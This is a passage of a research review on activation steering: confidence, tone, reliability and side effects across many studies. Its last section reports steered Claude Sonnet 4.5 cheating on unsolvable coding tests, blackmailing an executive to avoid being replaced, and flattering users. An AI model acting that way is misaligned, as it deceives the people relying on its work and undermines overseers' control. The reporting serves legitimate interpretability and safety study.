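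The third phase supplied the causal evidence by steering Gemma 3 27B on 500 questions. The researchers built the steering vector from 25 questions on which the model's best answer was much more probable than abstaining and 25 on which the two were close in probability. Without steering, Gemma abstained on 28.2% of questions. Steering most strongly towards low confidence raised this to 66.5%, and steering most strongly towards high confidence lowered it to 7.0%. Accuracy on the questions it answered was 59.2% at the low-confidence extreme and 53.7% at the high-confidence extreme, where it attempted many more questions.

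Kumaran, Daw and colleagues then used mediation analysis, a statistical method that divides an effect among intermediate steps. They attributed 67.1% of the effect to a shift of probability from abstaining to the real answers, and 26.2% to a change in how readily Gemma abstained at a given level of confidence. They conclude that steering works mainly by changing confidence rather than the rule that turns confidence into a decision.

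The large change in abstention is convincing, but interpreting it as an effect of confidence is less secure. Abstaining was always option "5", and the average probability of "5" differed between the two groups of questions behind the vector (0.12 and 0.27). The vector may therefore partly encode a preference for or against that digit. The mediation analysis has a related problem. Gemma picks the most probable option, so it abstains exactly when "5" is more probable than every answer. The main intermediate step is the change in the gap between "5" and the answers, which is nearly the same thing as the decision. Varying the label for abstaining would help to separate confidence from a preference for "5".

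In the fourth phase, the researchers told GPT-4o to abstain when its confidence was below a threshold, which they varied from 0% to 100%. The threshold and the first-phase probability affected abstention about equally. GPT-4o was more cautious than its instructions required. At 80% confidence, it abstained half the time when the threshold was 46%. Gemma rarely abstained under the same prompt, so the researchers tried 20 paraphrases and used the one that produced the most abstention at the highest threshold. Because this phase changed the instructions and not the activations, it shows that models can apply a confidence rule but doesn't identify which direction represents confidence.

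### Controls for a causal claim about tone

Showing that a direction causes the tone requires comparing it with random directions of equal size, intervening at neutral positions, keeping activations within their normal range, and scoring outcomes on free text. The two confidence studies meet only some of these requirements.

Neither study compared its vector with random directions. This comparison is needed even if the vector raises confidence and its reverse lowers it, because for small steps any direction that raises a rating will lower it when reversed. Random directions can also have sizeable effects. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an OLMo model towards or away from social events in stories, and a random direction reduced such events by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at double that strength. The direction under test did much better, differing from the random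 one by +23.7 and −17.8 points at the lower strength. But one random direction is little evidence of how others would perform. If an extracted direction were no better than random, it would still outperform all of n random directions with a probability of 1 ÷ (n + 1). Reducing that chance to 5% takes 19 random directions.

Random vectors of equal length are a weak control, because most of them point along axes that the model hardly uses. A stricter control is a vector extracted from the same texts after their labels have been shuffled, which preserves the ways those texts usually vary. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, used both controls, along with directions that disturbed the model's output on unrelated text as much as the real vectors did. Across four models and seven behaviours, including sycophancy and refusal, the real vectors clearly outperformed all three controls. Raj also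 chose the layer and steering strength before testing on new examples.

Intervening at a neutral position tests whether the location matters. In the study by Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, the same kind of intervention changed the model's confidence rating at the line break but not one token later, even though probes could decode confidence at both positions. So a disturbance near the answer doesn't always change the rating. The result doesn't show that the direction matters, since a random vector at the line break might also have changed the rating. Researchers studying tone often add the vector at every token the model writes, which leaves no obvious neutral position and makes comparisons with random directions more important.

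An intervention can also push activations to values that the model never produces naturally, and the output may then reflect a malfunction. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) reports tentative evidence that some ways of disrupting the input do this. Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues compared steered activations with natural ones and describe the changes as "well within" the natural range. Their figures support this for the weaker setting but not quite for the stronger one. At the line break, 95% of pairs of natural activations had a cosine similarity of at least 0.998, which corresponds to an angle of at most about 3.6 degrees. The stronger setting gave similarities of 0.992 and 0.994, or about 6 to 7 degrees. The length of the activations stayed within the natural range. The larger angles do little to weaken the result, because weaker steering also worked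 and equally large shifts at the neutral token had no effect.

For tone, the most important choice in such a test may be which outcome to measure. Gao, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *What Does Activation Steering Control?*, extracted vectors from multiple-choice questions about social norms, where A meant "taboo", B "normal" and C "expected". They then changed what the letters meant and steered with the same vectors. In one arrangement, A meant "expected", B "taboo" and C "normal". Steering still shifted the relative log-probability by 3.0 towards the original letters, while the shift towards the intended meanings was −0.33. Steering would have appeared successful in a test that kept the original letter meanings. On another dataset of moral judgments, steering followed the meaning more than the letter, so the problem is not universal, but a score on fixed options cannot distinguish the two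 cases.

Gao, Peng and colleagues also found that multiple-choice scores and written responses could lead to different conclusions about the same vector, and Raj found that effects on fixed options carried over unevenly to free text. A causal test for tone therefore has to measure complete replies, as Ji and colleagues did for verbal uncertainty. The ratings should come from people or judges who do not know which replies were steered, and should be reported for each prompt, because an average can hide prompts on which steering has no effect or the opposite effect.

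## How reliably steering changes the tone of generated text

A steering vector that makes replies more assertive on average may still fail on many of them. For a single prompt, the effect of steering is

effect = score of the steered reply − score of the unsteered reply

where the score might be readers' average rating of assertiveness. Suppose that steering raises the score by 2 points on seven prompts out of ten and lowers it by 1 point on the other three. The average effect is a gain of 1.1 points, but 30% of the prompts moved the wrong way. Replies vary from one sample to the next, so a vector that did nothing would appear to move about half of the prompts the wrong way.

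Reliability also depends on how the effect changes with the steering strength α (dose-response) and whether it holds on prompts unlike those used to build the vector (transfer). The practical benchmark for a steering vector is a prompt instruction, since there is little reason to use the vector if writing "be less assertive" in the prompt works better.

### What readers notice

Most studies score steered text with a classifier or an LLM judge, but Diallo, Dworatzyk and colleagues (2026) had people score it in *The Effectiveness of Style Vectors for Steering Large Language Models*. They built vectors for emotional tone from about 54,000 Reddit comments labelled by emotion. The vector for fear, for example, is the average activation of the fearful comments minus the mean of the averages for the other categories. They added each vector at every layer of a version of Llama 3 8B, at eight strengths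 from 0 to 0.35.

For each of 19 prompts, the model wrote one text for each combination of emotion and steering strength. Each of 190 English speakers read the texts for one prompt and rated from 0 to 7 how strongly each text conveyed each of six emotions. The study collected over 7,000 ratings. The last column below gives the correlation, across the eight steering strengths, between people's average ratings and an automatic emotion classifier's scores.

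| Target emotion | Rating without steering | Rating at 0.35 | Correlation with classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disgust | 0.75 | 4.86 | 0.99 |
| Fear | 0.85 | 4.80 | 0.97 |
| Sadness | 1.35 | 3.54 | 0.97 |
| Joy | 2.57 | 3.83 | 0.81 |
| Anger | 0.91 | 3.10 | 0.76 |
| Surprise | 1.47 | 1.18 | 0.16 |

Steering worked for five emotions, including fear, but failed for surprise. A shortage of examples doesn't explain the failure, because the dataset had 5,839 comments expressing surprise and only 814 expressing fear.

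Diallo and colleagues recommend a strength of about 0.15 as a compromise, because higher strengths made the emotions stronger but the texts harder to understand. The figure applies only to these vectors, added at every layer of this model.

The paper highlights effect sizes of 0.616 for disgust, 0.540 for fear and 0.042 for surprise. These measure how much ratings of an emotion depended on which emotion the researchers steered towards, averaged over all steering strengths, so they are not effects of strength itself. The corresponding figures for strength are 0.291, 0.113 and 0.043, but these average over all six target emotions, including joy. The most relevant figure is the interaction, which measures how much the effect of strength on an emotion's ratings depended on the target emotion. It is 0.238 for disgust, 0.179 for fear and 0.013 for surprise. All three sets of figures support a clear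 effect for disgust and fear and almost none for surprise.

Ten people rated each text, but the model wrote only one text for each combination of prompt, emotion and strength. Each average in the table therefore comes from 19 texts, one per prompt, and doesn't show for how many prompts the tone moved the wrong way.

The classifier's scores correlated with readers' ratings at 0.78 on average over the six emotions. This is weaker evidence for automatic scoring than it seems, because each correlation comes from only eight points, and any two curves that both rise with steering strength will correlate highly, even if the classifier and the readers disagree about individual texts. Steering towards anger raised the classifier's anger score only from about 0.05 to 0.2 out of 1, while its disgust score rose from 0.2 to just over 0.5. Someone relying on the classifier would have concluded that steering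 towards anger mostly failed, although readers found the texts angrier.

A single reader is a poor substitute for the classifier. For the five emotions that responded to steering, one person's ratings had a reliability of 0.24 to 0.43, compared with 0.71 to 0.87 for the average of ten people's ratings. A test of steered assertiveness would probably need several readers per text too.

### Dose-response

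Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, tested a wider range of strengths, from 1 to 20, on 50 behaviours in Llama 3.1 8B. The behaviours included formatting habits, personality traits, harmful tendencies such as manipulation, stock characters such as pirates, and public figures such as Marie Curie. Bas and Novak built the vectors the same way as persona vectors and added them at one layer. GPT-4.1 scored the replies for the target behaviour, coherence and relevance to the question.

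The score for the target behaviour rose at low steering strengths, peaked at low to moderate ones, and then fell. Coherence and relevance fell throughout and approached zero at the highest strengths. The target behaviour probably declined because incoherent text cannot express a personality. The emotion ratings in the previous study mostly kept rising, but Diallo and colleagues had excluded strengths above 0.35 because early tests produced badly degraded text. Their curves may therefore show only the rising part of this pattern.

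So if steering has too little effect, a larger α may not help. The best strength also depends on how much data was used to build the vector. With a vegan persona, for instance, vectors built from few examples worked best at low strengths, while vectors built from more examples kept working better as the strength increased. Bas and Novak attribute this to the larger sets having less noise.

The type of behaviour mattered as well, though the paper's two comparisons rank the types differently. In the tests of strength, stock characters and formatting habits reached the highest peaks, and personality traits peaked lower and declined sooner. In the comparison with prompting, personality traits had the highest scores:

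| Behaviour type | Steering | Prompting the same model |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Harmful tendencies | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Stock characters | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | 51.4 | 89.1 |

The paper does not explain the discrepancy. Results also varied between formatting habits. Steering produced double spacing effectively but often did worse than prompting at producing capital letters.

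Public figures did badly in both comparisons. Bas and Novak conclude that steering can shift a model's disposition but can't supply knowledge, such as the facts of Marie Curie's life. If so, assertiveness should be relatively easy to steer, because it is a way of speaking and requires no special knowledge, but they did not test it. Although steering scored high for personality, steered replies across all behaviours averaged 44.0 out of 100 for relevance and 49.3 for coherence, compared with about 79–82 and 88 for prompted replies. These averages may understate the quality of steered replies if they include ones written at excessive steering strengths.

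### Prompts that move the wrong way

Research on steering's failures on individual prompts largely began with *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (Tan et al., 2024), which found that steering effects varied widely between prompts and between behaviours, and that vectors often worked less well when the prompts changed. *Understanding (Un)reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, Eickhoff et al., 2025) investigated why, using the same model, Llama-2-7B-Chat, and 36 sets of multiple-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality.

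Each question has one answer that matches the target behaviour and one that doesn't. The researchers measured the effect of steering as the change in the difference between the two answers' logits, the raw scores that the model converts into probabilities. This measurement involves no random sampling, so a negative effect on a question means that steering did shift the model away from the target behaviour, though perhaps not enough to change its answer.

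Steering shifted the model's answers the wrong way on about a third of the questions, with the share ranging from 3% to 50% between datasets. In the six easiest datasets to steer, the average effect was between 2.1 and 3.2, which multiplies the odds of the matching answer by roughly 8 to 23. In the six hardest, steering shifted answers the wrong way on about half of the questions, as expected from a vector with no consistent effect.

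Braun and colleagues identified two geometric measures that predict which datasets will be hard to steer. Each training question yields a difference vector, the activation with the matching answer minus the activation with the other answer, and the steering vector is the average of these differences. One of the measures, directional agreement, is the average cosine similarity between the difference vectors and the steering vector.

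For example, the difference vectors (3, 1), (3, −1) and (3, 0) mostly agree. Their average is (3, 0), and their directional agreement is 0.97. The vectors (3, 1), (2, −3) and (−1, 2) average (1.33, 0), but their directional agreement is only 0.35. Steering along this second average would move the third question away from its matching answer, because that question's difference vector, (−1, 2), points partly in the opposite direction.

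The scattered differences are about as long as the others, but they largely cancel when averaged. Braun measured this cancellation by dividing the average length of the differences by the length of the steering vector. The ratio has a minimum of 1, when all the differences point the same way. It was around 2 for the datasets that were easiest to steer and above 4 for the hardest. The lengths varied by a similar amount relative to their average in all the datasets, so the problem is mainly that the differences point in different directions.

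The other measure is separability along the steering vector. The researchers projected the training activations onto the vector and calculated

d′ = gap between the two groups' averages ÷ typical spread within a group

When the averages of two groups of activations are 4 apart and each group has a spread of 1, d′ (the gap divided by the spread) is 4 and the groups barely overlap. Increasing the spread to 8 lowers d′ to 0.5, and the groups overlap heavily. At that spread, adding the same vector to every activation in a group moves the group's average to the right place but leaves many individual activations on the wrong side of the boundary between the groups.

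Neither measure proves what causes the failures, but Braun suggests that both reflect whether the model represents the behaviour along a single consistent direction. If it doesn't, more data will not help, because the average will converge on a direction that works for only some prompts. In his tests, about 150 pairs of activations were enough to stabilise the steering vector's direction for most datasets, including many that were hard to steer.

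Changing the training prompts did not solve the problem either. Vectors from different types of prompt tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets, often with correlations above 0.8, but on individual questions the correlations were much more mixed and sometimes negative. The average effect of steering therefore seems to depend mostly on the behaviour, while which questions move the wrong way depends partly on the vector.

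Another weakness of multiple-choice questions, which free text does not share, is that a vector may partly reflect the answer tokens instead of their meaning, as in the tests by Gao, Peng and colleagues. Braun reports that Tan and colleagues attributed much of the variation between questions to these tokens. The one-third figure may therefore be too high or too low for the tone of free text.

### Whether a good probe makes a good steering vector

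Accuracy at detecting assertive text may not predict success at producing it. Across 50 behaviours, Bas and Novak found almost no correlation (−0.05) between how well positive and negative examples were separated and the average score of the steered replies.

This doesn't necessarily contradict the result for d′, because the two studies measured different things. Bas and Novak describe their measure in one place as a difference in activations and in another as a difference in how strongly the training texts expressed the trait. In neither place do they mention dividing by the spread, as d′ does, so datasets with d′ values of 4 and 0.5 could have the same separation on their measure. They also scored free text rather than answer probabilities, so a vector could fail their test by making the text incoherent.

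Braun also fitted logistic regression probes to the activations. Even for a dataset that was hard to steer, where the two groups overlapped heavily along the steering vector, the probe separated them with minimal overlap. But he measured this separation on the probe's own 1,000 training activations, few enough for the probe to have memorised them, so the result doesn't show that a probe can detect a behaviour in new examples when steering can't control it.

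A probe's accuracy is poor evidence that its weights will steer well. A low d′ along the steering vector, preferably calculated on examples that weren't used to extract the vector, is a useful warning that steering may fail. A high d′ makes success more likely but doesn't guarantee it.

### Steering compared with asking for the tone

The broadest comparison with prompting is SteerScope, a set of tests that Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) introduced in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*. It covers 23 methods, of which 19 change activations, two use prompts and two retrain the model's weights. The researchers tested them on the 2-billion- and 9-billion-parameter versions of Google's Gemma 2, with up to 500 target concepts. Of the 15 metrics, one measures how clearly a reply expresses the concept, on a scale from 0 to 2, 11 measure side effects, and the other three measure transfer to other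 languages and dependence on training data.

In the main prompting method, another language model wrote an instruction for each concept. No activation method expressed the concepts more strongly than these instructions without causing greater side effects on average. The activation method that did best on an established benchmark raised expression by 1.20 points in the smaller model and 1.30 in the larger one. Its side effects averaged a loss of 11–12% of each metric's range.

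The average arbitrarily gives all eleven side effects equal weight, so Yang and colleagues repeated the comparison with a million random sets of weights. In at least 99.8% of them, no activation method beat the instruction on both expression and side effects. With weights concentrated on a few metrics, the figure was 89% for the smaller model and 92% for the larger one. Someone who cares about only one or two side effects might therefore prefer steering.

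Using a probe's weights as a steering vector worked badly. In the smaller model, it raised the overall score, which combines expression, relevance and fluency on a scale from 0 to 2, by less than 0.1. Using a difference in means worked better, raising expression by 0.31, but the instruction raised it by 0.96.

SteerScope also tested vectors built from English examples on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The difference in means raised expression by 0.31 in these languages too, but the loss of relevance grew from 0.27 to 0.61 points and the loss of fluency from 0.26 to 0.58. The instruction kept all of its overall gain, while the difference in means kept only 46%, a drop that would not have shown up in measurements of the target concept alone.

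SteerScope's results apply less to tone than to topics, because it instructs the model to include content about a concept even where it seems out of place, whereas a change of tone should leave the content unchanged. Gemma 2 also dates from 2024, and newer models may respond differently to both methods.

Defenders of steering usually point out that its strength is adjustable, since α can be set anywhere in a range while an instruction gives one level of expression. Yang and colleagues accept this point, and some steering methods in their tests reached higher levels of expression than the instruction did. Adjustable strength could help a developer who wants slightly less assertive answers that aren't full of hedges. The advantage depends on a smooth dose-response curve, which the inverted U guarantees only at low strengths. Prompts can also vary in degree, from "slightly less assertive" to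 "very tentative". A fair test would compare a range of steering strengths with a range of such instructions, but none of these studies did that.

### Varying the strength from token to token

Ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token, whether the model is choosing between "certainly" and "perhaps" or completing a place name. Some newer methods, including one by Vogels and colleagues, adjust the strength so that every activation ends up with a similar projection on the direction. With a target of 3, such a method would add 0.2 to a projection of 2.8 and 2 to a projection of 1. This reduces the risk of steering too hard where the tone is already strong.

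Heyman and Vandeputte (2026), in *Steer Like the LLM*, based their approach to steering on prompting, which also works by changing activations. To measure this change, they had a model write replies under an instruction, such as one to be sycophantic. They then processed the same replies with and without the instruction and subtracted one set of activations from the other. The instruction changed the activations strongly at some tokens and barely at all at others.

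Their method, called prompt steering replacement, imitates this pattern:

h becomes h + α · g(h) · v, where g(h) = max(0, w · h + b)

The function g is a small probe that computes the steering strength for each token from that token's activation. If w · h + b is −0.4 at one token and 1.5 at another, the method leaves the first activation unchanged and adds 1.5α times the vector to the second. Training uses only replies in which the instruction worked, and adjusts v, w and b until the steered activations resemble those the instruction produced.

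They tested the method on the three main traits from the persona vectors study. To make the comparison fair, they adjusted α until the steered replies were as coherent as the prompted ones, and then compared how strongly the replies showed the trait, from 0 to 100:

| Method | Llama-3.2-3B | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in means, one layer | 28.9 | 30.2 | 34.8 |
| Trained vector, constant strength, one layer | 57.4 | 50.1 | 48.8 |
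| Trained vector, strength varies by token, one layer | 66.8 | 74.7 | 60.9 |
| Trained vectors, constant strength, all layers | 95.8 | 91.3 | 83.6 |
| Trained vectors, strength varies by token, all layers | 92.5 | 96.4 | 83.9 |
| Instruction in the prompt | 91.5 | 95.7 | 71.6 |

Varying the strength by token helped considerably when steering at one layer but made little difference when steering at all layers. Most of the improvement over the difference-in-means method came from training the vectors and using more layers. Heyman and Vandeputte suggest that when the strength is constant, the model itself shifts the effect towards the appropriate tokens in later layers.

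The all-layer version with varying strength outperformed the instruction in all three models, but in SteerScope it had greater side effects than the instruction. These results are compatible because Heyman and Vandeputte held only coherence constant in their comparison, while Yang and colleagues also measured effects on safety and on abilities such as mathematics.

A developer can also combine steering with an instruction. On a test of formatting instructions, using the single-layer version with varying strength alongside the prompt raised accuracy from 72.5% to 89.8% in Phi-3-mini and from 85.7% to 93.1% in Gemma-2-9B. Coherence fell by 2.4 points out of 100 in Phi-3-mini and 0.2 in Gemma-2-9B. For this test, the method was trained to make the instructed reply more likely, because matching the activations worked less well for formatting.

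## Side effects of steering tone

A vector that gives answers the intended tone may still be unusable if it also makes them less accurate or less complete, or changes what the model is willing to do. In *Steering Safely or Off a Cliff?*, Goyal and Daumé define specificity as how well an intervention leaves everything else unchanged, and they distinguish three kinds. For a vector that makes answers less assertive, general specificity means that the model stays fluent and solves mathematics problems as well as before. Control specificity means that properties closely related to the target are also preserved, so the model still corrects a user's mistakes. Robust specificity means that it does so even on unusual prompts, for instance when the user insists on the mistake. Most of the steering studies they reviewed tested general specificity at best.

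### How steering one behaviour changes others

SteerScope averaged eleven side effects over hundreds of steered concepts, which hides how any two behaviours affect each other. Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, drew up a list of 67 behaviours and measured how steering each one changes all the others. The list runs from coding habits to safety, and several entries concern tone:

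- uncertainty disclosure: saying how confident the answer is and what the model doesn't know
- evidence-boundedness: hedging or declining when evidence is thin, instead of filling the gap with confident assertions
- empathy, de-escalation and tone consistency

Assertiveness and persuasiveness are not on the list, so the results bear on them only through these relatives.

The researchers extracted a difference-in-means vector for each of 67 behaviours from about 50 pairs of prompts and added it at one middle layer, at every token. Some vectors didn't reliably change the behaviour they were extracted for, which left 52 steerable behaviours in Gemma-3-4B, 52 in Gemma-3-12B and 47 in Qwen2.5-7B. The researchers still measured side effects on all 67.

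For each vector, they found the widest range of negative and positive steering strengths at which the text did not degenerate. They then chose five strengths within that range and generated four replies to each of 96 prompts at each strength. The prompts included ambiguous requests, angry complaints and coding problems, because a behaviour such as de-escalation can only appear if someone is upset. An LLM judge, Gemma-4-31B, scored every reply on every behaviour from 1 to 4. Each model wrote about 128,000 replies.

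For a single prompt, the effect of steering behaviour i on behaviour j is the slope of the line that best fits j's scores against the steering strength. The cross-effect combines the slopes:

Δ(i, j) = (average slope over the prompts) × (width of the range of strengths)

If the range runs from −0.05 to 0.05 and j's score rises by 3 points per unit of strength, the cross-effect is 3 × 0.1 = 0.3 points.

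Depending on the model, 33–50% of the pairs had a statistically significant cross-effect, or 22–33 side effects for each steered behaviour. The median significant effect was 0.20–0.25 points on the four-point scale. This is the change across the whole steering range, from suppression to amplification, so going from no steering to the maximum would produce only about half of it. A few effects were much larger. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards clear explanations of policy raised initiative, the habit of volunteering suggestions, by 1.09 points.

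Steering in a random direction changed scores by only about 0.007 points, even at 7.5 times the usual strength. However, that check covered six combinations with one sample each, and random directions are a weak control. The effects ranked similarly in two separate halves of the prompts, with correlations of 0.73–0.86, which is better evidence that they are real.

The scores are less reliable. A second LLM judge's scores closely matched the first's, but a human check of 15 behaviours met the paper's standard, a rank correlation of 0.70, for only four, including empathy. The human rater was one of the paper's authors, who corrected ratings that a language model had drafted. For most of the 67 behaviours, the cross-effects therefore reflect an LLM judge's ratings, which may differ from what readers would perceive.

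### Elaboration, terseness and one-way effects

The results form a matrix, with a row for each steered behaviour and a column for each measured one. If every behaviour affected the others in its own way, no simple formula would reproduce the matrix. In all three models, however, one pattern accounts for about 64% of its variance:

Δ(i, j) ≈ aᵢ × bⱼ

Here aᵢ is how much more elaborate replies become when behaviour i is steered, and bⱼ is how much behaviour j's score rises when replies become more elaborate. Scores for initiative, worked examples and step-by-step teaching rise with elaboration, while those for minimal answers and punchy advertising copy fall. Many different vectors therefore have a similar side effect of making the model say more or say less.

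The pattern remained after Ong and colleagues removed the relationship between length and score that they had measured in unsteered replies, which suggests that it doesn't arise simply because the judge gives longer replies higher scores. It also hardly appears in unsteered text, where the leading pattern explains only 9–10% of the variation in scores. However, between 43% and 50% of the individual side effects came mostly from something other than this pattern.

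Steering a model toward less assertive answers may also make them longer or shorter. If they become longer, readers might prefer them or find them more cautious because of the extra explanation rather than the tone. Tests of steered tone should therefore also report the answers' length and completeness.

Two traits can also have opposite effects on each other. In Gemma-3-4B, steering towards thoroughness increased uncertainty disclosure, but steering towards uncertainty disclosure reduced thoroughness. The effects had opposite signs in 18–26% of pairs where both were significant, and nearly all of these pairs passed further reliability tests.

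The formula above shows how this can happen. Suppose steering towards thoroughness makes replies more elaborate (a = 1), and elaborate replies tend to mention more doubts (b = 0.5) because they have room for caveats. The effect on uncertainty disclosure is then +0.5. Suppose also that steering towards uncertainty disclosure makes replies terser (a = −0.4), because replies that admit doubt are often short, and that more elaborate replies are much more thorough (b = 1). The effect on thoroughness is then −0.4.

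### Forecasting side effects

Researchers often check for side effects by calculating the cosine similarity between two steering vectors. A positive similarity predicts that steering toward either behaviour will raise the other, and a negative one predicts that it will lower the other. Because the similarity is the same in both directions, it can't predict cases where steering toward one behaviour raises a second but steering toward the second lowers the first.

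Ong and colleagues forecast the effects in a way that depends on the order. They represent the steered behaviour by its steering vector, v, and the measured behaviour by a linear probe, r, which predicts the judge's score from the activation at a layer four or five layers later. In between, they use a matrix W that predicts the later activation from the earlier one. Both the probes and W come from 1,288–2,039 ordinary replies, so the forecast needs no steering at all:

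forecast = (Wv) · r

The method estimates how the next few layers will change the added vector, then measures how far the resulting vector extends along the probe direction for the other behaviour.

Consider a two-dimensional example in which W leaves the first coordinate alone and doubles the second:

| Behaviour | Steering vector v | After the layers, Wv | Probe r |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thoroughness | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0.8, −0.6) |
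| Uncertainty disclosure | (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 1.6) | (0.6, 0.8) |

The forecast is that steering thoroughness will raise uncertainty disclosure by 1 × 0.6 + 0 × 0.8 = 0.6, but steering uncertainty disclosure will lower thoroughness by 0.48 (0.6 × 0.8 − 1.6 × 0.6 = −0.48). Without W, the forecast change in thoroughness would have been zero. The cosine similarity of the two steering vectors, 0.6, suggests instead that each behaviour raises the other.

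The researchers tested the method by forecasting the side effects of each behaviour without using any of its measured effects. They limited the main test to measured behaviours that a probe could detect well. The table shows the correlation between the forecast and actual rankings of side effects, and how often each method predicts the correct sign among the 10% of pairs for which it predicts the largest effects.

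| | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-3-12B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation, cosine similarity | 0.15 | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| Rank correlation, forecast | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.35 |
| Correct signs, cosine similarity | 66% | 75% | 67% |
| Correct signs, forecast | 68% | 78% | 71% |

The forecast is clearly better at ranking side effects, though still far below the 0.83–0.91 that measurement noise would allow. Ong and colleagues highlight that it predicted the sign correctly 68–78% of the time, compared with 50–58% for always guessing the more common sign. But cosine similarity did almost as well, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant in any of the models.

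The argument about asymmetry makes this seem more surprising than it is. Cosine similarity must get one sign wrong in every pair with opposite effects, but there were only 39, 95 and 53 such pairs in the three models, or 4–7% of the significant effects between steerable behaviours. Its other errors must have a different cause. Unlike cosine similarity, the forecast can cover behaviours for which no working steering vector exists.

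The forecast doesn't predict the size of a side effect well either. A list of behaviours that respond to almost any steering identified the largest effects more accurately. The 10% of pairs that the forecast flagged included only 18–23% of the large effects, although the forecast gave the right sign for at least 90% of those. Most of the remaining error seems to come from the probes, since replacing Wv with the activation change that steering actually produced improved the ranking only modestly. A developer could use the forecast to decide which side effects to test first, but it can't replace the tests.

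### Side effects on style and argument

Instructions in a prompt have side effects on style too. In *Revealing Side Effects of Using Style Features on Conversational Agents*, Cho, Yuan and colleagues (2026) collected from 125 research papers 13 styles that developers often request, including friendly, professional and expert. They used prompts alone to make eight models reply in each style, and kept the length of the replies roughly constant. An LLM judge compared each styled reply with a neutral one and chose the one that better displayed a particular style. If the judge chose the styled reply 50% of the time, the instruction had no effect on that style.

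For styles that the instruction did not mention, win rates differed from 50% by an average of 16.6 percentage points. Much of this is harmless, since few people would object if a friendly reply also seemed caring. But some styles conflict. In everyday conversations, asking for friendliness made replies less professional in six of the eight models. With Gemma-4-31B, the judge found the friendly reply more professional than the neutral one only 16% of the time. The replies were of similar length, so length alone can't explain these effects.

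Prompting could also have asymmetric side effects. Asking for helpfulness made replies more outgoing, but asking for an outgoing style made them less helpful.

Friendliness and professionalism may conflict because the words that make a reply friendly also make it sound less professional. In one model that Cho, Yuan and colleagues examined closely, friendly replies contained more words such as "wonderful" and "lovely", along with reassurance and offers of further help. A side effect of this kind comes from how people understand the text, so even a perfectly isolated direction in the activations would not remove it.

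Adarsh, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *When Steering Shifts Discourse*, tested how steering changes the way a text is argued. They steered three models of 8–9 billion parameters for 11 behaviours unrelated to tone, such as preferring immediate rewards or seeking wealth. An LLM judge scored the steered and unsteered replies on 15 properties of discourse, including formality, evidence, ambiguity and depth of reasoning.

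Of the 495 combinations of model, behaviour and property, 424 (86%) showed a significant change. Ambiguity increased in 94% of its tests and contradiction in 91%. Claims had less supporting evidence in 49% of tests and more in 33%. Perplexity, a common measure of how improbable a text is under a language model, would not have revealed most of these changes, since its correlation with any of the properties was at most 0.38.

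The 86% figure shows that changes are widespread, but they may be small, because tests with hundreds of replies can detect small differences. Ambiguity and contradiction increased consistently where they appeared, but they appeared in fewer than 15% of the pairs that a person checked. Each test combined replies steered towards the behaviour with replies steered away from it, so an increase in contradiction suggests general damage to the text more than an effect of the behaviour itself.

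Adarsh and colleagues started with 26 properties and dropped those on which the judge and a human annotator disagreed too often about the direction of change. The cutoff was a weighted kappa of 0.41, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. Hedging scored 0.34 and persuasion 0.21, so they dropped both. The study shows that steering for something else can change a text's formality and use of evidence, but without those two properties it doesn't show whether steering also changes how confident the text sounds.

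### From tone to conduct

Steering the tone of a language model that runs code or sends emails can also change its actions. Sofroniew and colleagues tested this in Claude Sonnet 4.5 with the emotion vectors they had extracted from stories. They express steering strength as a fraction of an activation's typical length, so a strength of 0.05 means adding a vector 5% as long.

In the first experiment, the model chose between pairs of activities, and the researchers converted its choices into Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. Steering with the "blissful" vector while the model read about an activity raised that activity's rating by 212 points on average, and steering with the "hostile" vector lowered it by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity that the model had chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77% of the time with the "blissful" vector and 15% with the "hostile"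 one. Across 35 emotions, the effect of steering correlated strongly (0.85) with how well the vector had predicted preferences without steering.

The main experiments concerned misconduct. In one, the model had to write code that passed a set of tests, but no honest solution could pass them all. It could admit this or cheat, for example by writing code that worked only for the test cases. Across seven such tasks, the rate of cheating rose from about 5% to 70% as the strength of the "desperate" vector went from −0.1 to 0.1. With the "calm" vector, it fell from about 65% to 10%.

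In another experiment, the model played a company's email assistant that was about to be replaced. It found that the executive in charge was having an affair and could use this for blackmail. The researchers used an earlier version of Sonnet 4.5 for this experiment because the final version too readily identified the scenario as a test. The table gives results for one cheating task and one version of the blackmail scenario.

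| Steering at strength 0.05 | Cheating | Blackmail |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 22% |
| Towards "desperate" | 100% | 72% |
| Away from "desperate" | 0% | 0% |
| Towards "calm" | 0% | 0% |
| Away from "calm" | 100% | 66% |

These changes are large given how small the vectors are relative to the activations. They also don't seem to result from a general disturbance, since the "happy" and "sad" vectors both reduced blackmail.

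The result for nervousness is the most relevant to assertive tone. Steering away from "nervous" increased blackmail, and the model's reasoning became confident and showed few moral reservations. Removing signs of nervousness to make an assistant sound more self-assured might therefore also make it less cautious. However, this result comes from one blackmail scenario, so it's unclear how often this would matter in ordinary use.

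Steering also exposed a trade-off between flattery and harshness. Sofroniew and colleagues tested steering on conversations in which a user makes an implausible claim or pushes back against an earlier answer. Adding the "happy", "loving" and "calm" vectors made the model more likely to agree inappropriately. Subtracting them reduced flattery but increased needless criticism.

In one example, a user believed that their paintings predicted disasters. Without steering, the model politely suggested that this was coincidence and proposed painting something specific and dated to test the idea. With the "loving" vector added at a strength of 0.1, it described the paintings as a gift and encouraged the user to paint with intention. Subtracting the same vector produced a blunter version of the original answer. Subtracting the "calm" vector made the model swear and urgently demand that the user see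 a psychiatrist. In this example, no setting of the "loving" vector combined warmth with a clear correction better than the unsteered model did.

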